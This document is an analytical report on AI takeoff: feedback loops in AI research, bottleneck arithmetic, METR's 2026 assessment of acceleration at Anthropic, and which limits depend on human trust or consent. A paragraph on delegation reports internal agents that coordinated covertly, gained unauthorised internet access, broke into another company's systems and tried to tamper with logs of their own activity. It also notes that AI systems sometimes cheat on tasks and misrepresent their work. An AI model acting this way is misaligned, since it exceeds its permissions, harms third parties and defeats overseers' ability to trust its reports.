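# Bottlenecks in AI takeoff and whether they depend on human psychology

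## What takeoff and bottlenecks are, and when a bottleneck is psychological

AI takeoff is a period in which progress in artificial intelligence (AI), or its effect on the world, becomes much faster than before. Most accounts of how it could begin involve a feedback loop: AI systems help with the research that produces better AI systems, and the better systems help more. Bottlenecks limit how fast this loop could run and how far its effects would spread beyond the companies that run it. A bottleneck is an input or step that limits the whole process however much the other inputs grow. Some bottlenecks are physical, such as the years it takes to build a chip factory. Others come from people, who can read only so much in a day and sometimes refuse help from a machine. Forecasts of takeoff therefore depend partly on psychology, though several of the best-known estimates leave it out.

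### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic account of the feedback loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

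The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument has an unstated requirement that the step repeat. One machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and each must be better at design than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, deny that an explosion follows even then. Ideas may get harder to find, so that each generation gains less than the one before, and progress becomes self-sustaining only if the gains outweigh that difficulty. Or the loop may have to wait for something that AI cannot supply. Good's premise covers only intellectual work, which leaves out at least part of obtaining chips, waiting for an experiment to finish and persuading a customer to buy the result.

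### What AI can do and what it changes

Researchers disagree about which period counts as takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as the period between human-level AI and superintelligent AI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In his classification, a slow takeoff lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days.

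Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used an earlier starting point. Davidson measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson's simulations gave a median of 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

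Davidson's measure concerns what AI systems could do, whether or not anyone lets them do it, and the simulations ignore delays between developing a system and deploying it. Davidson calls a speed-up in these abilities a capability takeoff, and a speed-up in what AI changes in the world an impact takeoff. Economic growth would be the natural measure of impact, and Davidson considered timing takeoff by how long growth takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year. The drawback Davidson saw was that capabilities might explode while bottlenecks kept output nearly flat.

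The gap between the two could be large. The same report roughly estimates that AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, if firms deployed it wherever it was profitable. How much of that is realized depends on firms, workers, customers and regulators. The gap can also close suddenly. A company might keep its strongest systems for its own research and release them late, so that the world feels the effects of several years of progress at once.

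### How a takeoff broadens

A takeoff that begins in software can spread to hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and the other parts of AI development that need no new hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so existing factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do everything from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories, so the number of chips grows.

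The loops run at different speeds. Training a new leading model takes about three months, but smaller adjustments to a finished model take much less. It takes many months to bring new chip technology into production and then build up a stock of the new chips. A new factory takes years. Forethought expects automation to arrive in the same order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe their own staff doing it and generate the data they need. Knowledge of chip research often passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, which leaves less for an AI system to learn from. Chip production requires advanced robotics, where progress has been comparatively slow.

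An acceleration driven by software alone, with hardware roughly fixed, would be a software intelligence explosion. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop would keep accelerating by itself after full automation at about 50%. The estimate rises to 75% with chip technology added, and to 90% with chip production. Forethought calls these numbers very rough and notes that the true likelihoods are lower, because the estimates leave out human bottlenecks such as regulation and conflict.

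That omission probably matters more as the loops widen. A software loop can run inside one company, on computers the company already controls. Chip factories need land, power, minerals and permits, so building them requires the consent of many people who have no stake in AI research. Forethought suggests that an explosion reaching into chip production would more heavily involve countries with a strong industrial base and permissive regulation.

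Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, useful for improving AI algorithms, from broad ones, useful across the economy. Only the narrow kind feeds back into AI research. An AI system could speed up its own improvement by getting better at optimizing training code, while its skill at running a warehouse or settling a dispute rose slowly. Whether broad capabilities keep pace depends on how much of each algorithmic gain carries over to them, and on whether that share shrinks as algorithms improve. It could shrink if practical skills require data that nobody has collected.

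Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to be narrow at first, mainly in work whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. They also allow for spillovers. For example, a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover a way of learning from very few examples, which would be useful everywhere. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible view by a different argument in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of AI beyond human level. They argue that if progress keeps accelerating, society may face a series of transformative changes instead of a single step when AI matches people.

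### Why removing one bottleneck exposes the next

The basic limit on speed is an idea from computing. In 1967 Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a program runs with extra processors when part of it has to run in sequence. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies his formula to people working with AI agents. Routine subtasks correspond to the parallel computation, and human thought about novel problems to the sequential part.

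Let s be the share of the work, counted in the time it originally took, that cannot go faster. Let the rest go k times faster. The new total time, as a fraction of the old, is s + (1 − s)/k, and the gain in speed is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

As k grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and the gain approaches 1/s. If a tenth of the work cannot go faster, the whole can never go more than ten times faster.

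If AI does 90 days' worth of work in a 100-day project 20 times faster, and people do the other ten days' worth as before, the automated part shrinks to 4.5 days and the project takes 14.5. The overall speedup is 1/(0.1 + 0.045), or about 6.9 times. The ten unchanged days now make up more than two thirds of the project, up from a tenth. Making the AI another five times faster would save 3.6 more days, for a total speedup of about 9.2 times.

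Now suppose the ten days consisted of six days of human review and four days of waiting for scarce computers. If reviewers can finish in half a day, the project takes nine days and the speedup rises to about 11 times. Waiting for computers, which was easy to overlook in the original schedule, now takes up almost half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole organisations, and the company reports that human review of code became a new bottleneck as the amount of AI-written code grew rapidly.

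Progress under these conditions tends to come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of training a model through two processes, where AI helps to improve only one. If both initially use the same amount of compute, a hundredfold improvement in one cuts the total roughly in half, and further improvement does almost nothing. Research looks explosive for a while, then stalls until AI begins to help with the other process. A spurt can also end because the improving process is close to its ceiling. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed.

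Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds a similar dependence inside AI research itself. Progress there depends on the share of research tasks that AI can perform and on efficiency, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power yields on tasks already automated. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do still limit progress, and if only the share of tasks grows, the same computing power is spread more thinly. The slower of the two therefore sets the pace, however fast the other improves. In Tadepalli's simulations, a software intelligence explosion occurs 49% of the time, and efficiency is the slower of the two 80% of the time.

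Amdahl's ceiling is the strict case, and it can mislead in two ways. First, it assumes a fixed amount of work. An organisation may respond to cheap routine labour by taking on more routine problems in the same time, as *The Novelty Bottleneck* notes, so total output can rise even when no single novel project finishes much sooner. Second, it assumes that extra work on one task never makes up for a shortfall on another. Economists call the ease of this replacement the elasticity of substitution, and even a modest amount raises the ceiling a great deal. With a tenth of tasks left to people and unlimited automated labour, Tadepalli's formula gives a ceiling of ten times the human-only output if no substitution is possible, and roughly 370 times at the elasticity in Tadepalli's calibration. A small human share of the work is therefore weak evidence of a low speed limit unless that share is also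 hard to replace with other work.

The time each round of the feedback loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time, can also limit takeoff. In a toy model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster machines, they double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. This result depends entirely on the rounds getting shorter. If some step has a minimum duration, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and capabilities cannot grow without limit by a fixed date, however large the gain per round. They could still grow faster than exponentially, so a minimum generation time rules out only the most extreme scenarios. A mandatory week of human review in each round would set such a minimum, and so would three months of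 training.

People disagree about how long any of these limits would last. Some forecasters expect a decade or more between AI that automates research and AI far beyond human ability, because hardware, data or theoretical insight will hold progress back. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that critics of this view think very capable systems would find ways around apparent bottlenecks. Genewein and colleagues add an economic reason to expect such attempts: tasks that still require people become bottlenecks, which raises the pressure to automate them. That pressure works well when the bottleneck is a shortage of skill, but it is less clear that it works when the bottleneck is a person who has the right to refuse.

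### When a bottleneck depends on people's minds

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale. He listed five limiting factors: the speed of the outside world, missing data, intrinsic complexity, physical laws and "constraints from humans". The human constraints include legal requirements on clinical trials, people's willingness to change their habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei expects all five factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but he expects intelligence to get around many of them later, for instance by helping to improve the clinical trial system. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gave more weight to human imperfections and to existing institutions and laws.

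The disagreement is hard to settle while "constraints from humans" groups together a fear, which can fade in a month, and a law written because of that fear, which can stay in force for decades. The relevant property is psychological dependence, meaning how much a bottleneck would change if people's attention, beliefs, trust or wishes changed while technology and resources stayed the same. This report sorts the cases that follow using two questions, which are a working test rather than an established method.

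1. Would the constraint change if people attended, believed, trusted or wanted differently, with technology and resources fixed?
2. Would it vanish if AI took the person's place?

The first question separates states of mind from circumstances, and the second separates what a person can do from their standing. Software can read in place of a tired reviewer, but it cannot vote in place of a citizen, because an election decided by machines' votes would not give anyone the people's consent.

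| What holds things up | Example | Would a change of mind move it? | Would it vanish if AI took the person's place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | An engineer has more code to check than hours to read it | Partly: the engineer could check samples | Yes, if the AI checks as well and others accept its verdict |
| Beliefs and trust | A manager doubts that an AI system's accounts are correct | Yes | Only if those who rely on the accounts trust the AI |
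| Preferences | A patient wants a human doctor, knowing that an AI diagnoses as well | Yes, but evidence alone will not change it | No: the replacement is what the patient objects to |
| Material interests | A worker's pay depends on keeping a task | Only a little: the loss is real | No: the replacement causes the loss |
| Physical delay involving people | A drug takes years to show its effects in a volunteer | No | No: the answer has to come from a human body |

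These limits can look alike from outside, since people may refuse to use an AI system out of doubt, taste or self-interest. We can tell them apart by what would overcome the refusal. Good evidence of reliability should persuade someone who merely doubts the system. It will not persuade a patient who values human company, and it may strengthen the opposition of a worker who now has proof that the system can do the job. Compensation might persuade that worker, but it uses resources, so this kind of bottleneck is only partly psychological.

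Attention doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because a shortage of it comes partly from a fixed capacity and partly from a standard that people set. Nobody can decide to read ten times faster, but people do decide how thoroughly to check what they read, depending on how much they trust the source and how much they fear a mistake.

Some human bottlenecks are not psychological in this sense. AI research may still need people for research taste, the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Cunningham and colleagues name AI systems' lack of taste as one reason human labour could become scarce. This bottleneck is a gap in AI capability, so more trust in AI would not remove it, but it would vanish once AI acquired the skill.

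A bottleneck can depend on psychology without anyone being unreasonable. A regulator who doubts a new system because nobody has tested it is responding correctly to the evidence. If the test takes two years, most of the delay is physical, and the psychological part is the regulator's decision about how much evidence is enough. Amodei's phrase "misplaced fears", which he uses with the examples of nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators, applies only when the fear exceeds what the evidence supports.

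A bottleneck can also depend on psychology either directly or through rules that people made. A customer who distrusts an automated service could change their mind and start using it tomorrow. Anthropic's essay gives three examples of things that more intelligence cannot do: learn what a drug does over decades of use, hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates, or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend. The drug example involves a physical delay. Friendship depends on psychology directly, because trust and affection take time to grow. The election date depends on it indirectly, because rules that reflect what people wanted in one period constrain people later. Even if every voter wanted an earlier election, they would have to wait unless enough of them and their representatives first went through the procedure for changing the constitution, which has its own delays.

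Psychology can also speed progress up. Cunningham and colleagues observe that AI companies' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. Those budgets pay for chips and researchers, so beliefs about the future affect the resources companies have today. The first question's condition that resources stay fixed therefore holds only at the moment when people change their minds. If investors lost confidence, the existing computers would keep running, but next year's order for chips would shrink. A shortage of computing power that looks purely physical can therefore result from what investors believe.

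Distrust among AI developers can also give them a reason to keep going, even though a manager's distrust of an AI system delays its use. Anthropic writes that slowing AI development to gain time would probably be good, and that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also warns that a slowdown could simply let the least cautious developers catch up.

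## AI research at Anthropic in 2026

The best public evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research is about one company, Anthropic. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. The finding doesn't show whether this speed-up will lead to further speed-ups. That depends on how much each gain in capability adds to research, and on several things that people at AI companies still provide or decide.

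### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of access, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

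The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give results between 1.1 and 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

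When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate drops to 1.4. METR suggests that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier figures are too low, part of the apparent speed-up is measurement error. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could be consistent with steady progress apart from one jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, but that the unreleased internal models rule this out.

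METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this estimate leaves out the compute researchers use to test their ideas. Companies have a strong incentive to give researchers more compute as they become more productive. When Tadepalli counts that extra compute separately, AI's share falls below half.

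The two figures partly measure different things. If Anthropic expanded its research computers because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI helped cause the expansion. But the expansion also required money and chips, which AI did not supply. Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for judging whether a feedback loop could run on fixed hardware.

People were still closely involved in all of this. METR reports that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR (2026) had anticipated this situation in a May review, which criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI had automated all of it.

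Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

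The public therefore has a conclusion about bottlenecks without the analysis behind it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the conclusion as saying that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This conclusion is meaningful because it comes from people who saw the internal data, but it covers only a year. METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

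### When acceleration sustains itself

A company can double its pace of progress without continuing to accelerate. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. Anthropic's inputs kept growing during the period METR studied, so the doubling is not a direct test of this. Two months before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues derived the condition required for self-sustaining acceleration.

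Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which is high when it takes little training compute to reach a given level of capability. Let R be research effort. In a standard economic model of innovation, which Charles Jones published in 1995, A improves at a speed of R^λ × A^(1−β). Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

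g = R^λ / A^β

As algorithms improve, this fraction's denominator grows, which slows progress. In most industries, only hiring more researchers offsets this. Plant breeding, for example, has needed ever more researchers to keep wheat yields rising at the same rate, because a better variety of wheat can't do the research that produces the next one.

AI adds a link from A back to R. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by k%, and a 1% gain in capability raises research effort by ε%. The top of the fraction then grows by λ × ε × k percent while the bottom grows by β percent. Growth speeds up if the top grows faster, which means that

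(λ/β) × ε × k > 1.

Progress accelerates only if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithms. If the product is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant exponential rate. If it is lower, progress slows unless someone adds more staff or computers. Because the quantities multiply, a very low value for one can stop the acceleration even when the other two are high.

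To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch index. They set the return to research at 1 and the response of capability to algorithms at 6.5, meaning that the score rises 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. (That factor is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale.) The condition becomes

1 × ε × 6.5 > 1,

so ε must be above about 0.15. In other words, each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

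The actual figure appears to have been lower. AI engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the index rose 16 points. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing it by 16 gives about 0.09. The product of the three quantities is 0.56, well short of 1. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining but that the return per point has been increasing.

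The fourfold uplift is the weakest number in this calculation. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this uplift would make AI worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. METR (2026), discussing a survey of technical workers, also doubted the size of such self-reported gains. If the true uplift was only twofold, the return per point was about 0.04.

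Experiments could eventually replace such reports. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The result compares two models on one task with a clear score, so it is weak evidence about research as a whole. But repeating the experiment with a range of tasks and models would measure the uplift per index point much more directly.

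### What METR's finding does to the estimate

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. The reasoning has three steps.

1. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If only algorithms sped up, they must have improved more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
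2. Algorithms depend on both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour sped up, labour must have increased by the square of that range, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is tenfold.

Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold, which is close, though self-reports are weak confirmation.

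Over the same 16 index points, a tenfold uplift implies a return of 0.14 per point, just below the threshold of 0.15. Reaching the threshold would take an uplift of about twelvefold. But Anthropic's models have gained points since Cunningham and colleagues made their calculation, and each additional point raises the uplift required. Over 20 points, for example, it would have to exceed twentyfold.

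An average over the whole period can also understate the current return. If the uplift rose from fourfold to tenfold while the index gained five points, the return over those points would be 0.18, which is above the threshold. METR's finding therefore moves the estimate from clearly below the threshold to somewhere near it. It does not show whether Anthropic is above or below it, particularly because Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused most of the speed-up. If Tadepalli is right about research compute, a smaller uplift would explain the same progress.

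Tom Davidson, whose earlier work on takeoff speeds the previous section describes, reaches a similarly mixed view in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate all of AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Compared with Davidson's earlier view, the link from capability to research labour looks much stronger. The link from labour to total research effort looks somewhat stronger, because a shortage of computers did not prevent the doubling, although it could still become a limit later. The link from effort back to capability looks slightly stronger, because some recent progress was easier to make.

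Davidson also points out that, because progress did get faster, each unit of research must have produced more if AI added less research labour than METR thinks. People who doubt that AI caused the speed-up therefore have a reason to be more confident about another link in the loop, the one from research to AI progress.

### After full automation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider what would happen once AI does all the research. In the simplest case, the number of chips is fixed, and algorithms that are 1% more efficient can run about 1% more AI researchers. The responses ε and k then multiply to 1, so whether progress accelerates depends on the return to research, λ/β, which Chan and colleagues call r. If r is above 1, progress accelerates because the growing AI workforce more than offsets diminishing returns.

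Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's analysis of historical data, which gives central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited and the uncertainty substantial. The estimates also come from a period when people did nearly all the research, and returns might differ for a workforce of millions of similar AI systems.

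This result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues, who found a loop too weak to sustain itself, because the two calculations describe different stages. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 and estimate how strongly AI feeds back into research while people still do much of it. Chan and colleagues assume that people do none of it. The table combines the figures to show roughly how much each assumption matters. It gives the product of the three quantities, which must exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself.

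| Uplift from AI over 16 index points | Return to research of 1 | Return of 1.2 | Return of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.07 |
| Tenfold | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.78 |

With the highest estimate of r, even the fourfold uplift would have been enough. However, the table treats an uplift in labour as an equal increase in total research effort. If experiments need computers as much as they need labour, as Cotra assumes, every figure in the table halves and none reaches 1. The available estimates therefore leave open whether the loop is already self-sustaining or only halfway to that point.

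Some sceptics, including the AI researcher François Chollet, argue that diminishing returns or more fundamental constraints prevent runaway self-improvement. Chan and colleagues agree that returns have diminished in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where steady progress has required many more researchers. But they argue that the values of r suggest an automated workforce would grow fast enough to compensate. Their argument is reasonable, but it relies on evidence from three subfields and depends on r staying high as the easier ideas run out.

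Another obstacle is that large training runs take months. Adjusting finished models and training more efficiently could both shorten the delay, but nobody has shown by how much. Shortages of computers for experiments or of suitable training data could also slow the loop.

METR itself considers the link between its measurements and broader real-world ability uncertain. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of them. This uncertainty matters less for the loop, which needs only the narrow capabilities useful in AI research.

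The hardest objection to assess is that some research tasks may resist automation. People's contribution matters most in those tasks. Chan and colleagues point to a model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such tasks. They also say that we have no empirical data on which tasks will prove difficult or how much they would slow progress.

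### Research taste and the choice of direction

There are signs that AI systems are developing research taste, the skill most often named as one they cannot take over. Without it, AI systems could run a thousand experiments, but progress would still depend on the few people who can tell which ten matter. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems in some situations predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed. Anthropic has reported a similar result for choosing the next step in a project. An automated system has also generated ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference.

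These successes are partial. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. Producing a workshop paper is also easier than making an advance that changes how a company trains its models. METR concluded that AI had not yet contributed on its own to the most important parts of training, which suggests that taste, or something like it, was still scarce in October 2026.

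AI can probably acquire research taste by predicting the results of experiments, running them and learning from its errors. Small experiments provide this feedback using little compute, but a single test of an idea that only works at the largest scale might use a large share of a company's computers. If AI gains taste unevenly, people will probably keep making the largest and least frequent decisions longest.

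Researchers with perfect taste could predict whether an idea will make a model more capable, which is a factual question. But how a company divides its computers between capability and safety research would still depend on what its leaders want. They could ask an AI system for advice or even let it decide, but that would also be their choice. Moving computers from capability to safety research would slow the loop without any change in technology. Outsiders know little about this choice at Anthropic. METR planned to check how the company divided its compute between capability and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

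### Willingness to delegate

Cunningham and colleagues separate what AI could do in research from what companies let it do. They call research automatable when AI working alone can make improvements at least as good as those human researchers make, at equal cost. Companies might still employ people because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

So far, reluctance to delegate does not seem to have delayed AI research much. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code that Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also estimates that AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Some research staff at leading companies delegate all their coding. These are companies' own figures, but they are evidence against the idea that researchers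 are holding back out of habit or pride.

The remaining caution is reasonable. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. More reliable systems would probably reduce this caution.

Bad experiences could also make people more cautious. OpenAI assigned about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their own activity. After such an incident, a company might reasonably delegate less even though its models had become more capable. Chan and colleagues worry more that people will step back from research and lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems.

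### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers about how they think automation will proceed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had done so previously, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Field and colleagues found them through publications, conference workshops, professional contacts and recommendations from other participants.

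Seventeen participants described a similar path. AI first speeds up programming while people oversee it closely. It then handles parts of a research project while people set the direction, and finally it runs complete research cycles. Their predictions diverged after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were. One professor expected that people would become the bottleneck at the last stage and that companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means".

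Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were divided on whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response if a developer crossed them. Almost all favoured measures to make development more transparent.

The sample cannot show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the one in seven who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews also took place just before the acceleration that METR measured, so some participants might answer differently now. The study is more useful for the reasons participants gave for their views, above all for expecting secrecy.

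### Rivalry between companies

Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced coding and research systems for their own use. Of the 20 who gave a clear prediction about whether companies would release models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. The most common argument for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors. Ten participants mentioned that companies would rather use limited computing power for their own research than for serving customers. The main pressure to release models was that companies need revenue and investors to fund further development.

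Rivalry probably speeds up automation inside each company. Chan and colleagues list the major competitive edge it would bring among the reasons to expect companies to automate AI research before most other work. A manager who insists on a slow human check has to worry that a competitor will skip it. But rivalry may waste effort across the industry, because companies that hide their results from one another are likely to repeat the same experiments. The net effect on speed is unclear, but secrecy makes any acceleration harder for outsiders to see.

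Anthropic's example suggests that a change of mind at one company would not be enough to slow AI development. On September 12, while METR's staff were working at Anthropic, Amodei urged the industry to slow the pace at which it improves AI capabilities. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, presented that appeal alongside METR's finding and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The appeal is compatible with the acceleration because Anthropic made its own slowdown conditional on other leading developers verifiably slowing down too.

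Companies also decide how to describe their own pace. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Cotra summarises as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the document, where it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called exceeding 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

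METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra goes further and reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The uncertainty range runs from 1.3 to 3, so the evidence alone cannot settle whether a company has passed 2, and the answer depends partly on who is judging and how cautious they are.

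Rival companies need verification, and independent measurement could help them trust one another enough to slow down together. But rivalry also gives each company a reason to limit verification. Anthropic, for example, withheld much of METR's evidence because it might help other developers move faster.

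## People checking what AI produces: code and research papers

AI can now produce code and research papers faster than people can read them. Someone usually still has to decide whether the code is safe to use or the paper is worth publishing, so the bottleneck shifts from producing the work to having people read and judge it.

### When coding becomes eight times faster

Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's job and AI makes the coding eight times faster. By Amdahl's formula, the whole job gets about 1.8 times faster (1/(0.5 + 0.0625)). Planning, discussing results and reading other people's code take as long as before, so they now fill 89% of the researcher's time.

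Figures from Anthropic show how this arithmetic can mislead. METR researcher Kwa (2026) analysed Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This figure measures the amount of code, not the speed of coding. In the example above, the researcher finishes 1.8 times as many projects with the same amount of code in each, and so produces 1.8 times as much code. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the original amount, so an eightfold rise would have been impossible if the example's assumptions held at Anthropic.

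Researchers there must therefore be using more code for each unit of other work. For example, they might run ten variants of an analysis instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Kwa models this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily code can replace other work. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps only with coding, and that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. Kwa then works out what an eightfold rise in code implies for each value of σ.

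| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The gain is almost the same in each row because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so coding must have become enormously faster to explain the extra code, whereas a modest speed-up is enough if code is a good replacement, because researchers then move into coding. The effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises about 7.4 times, so the agreement between rows is partly luck.

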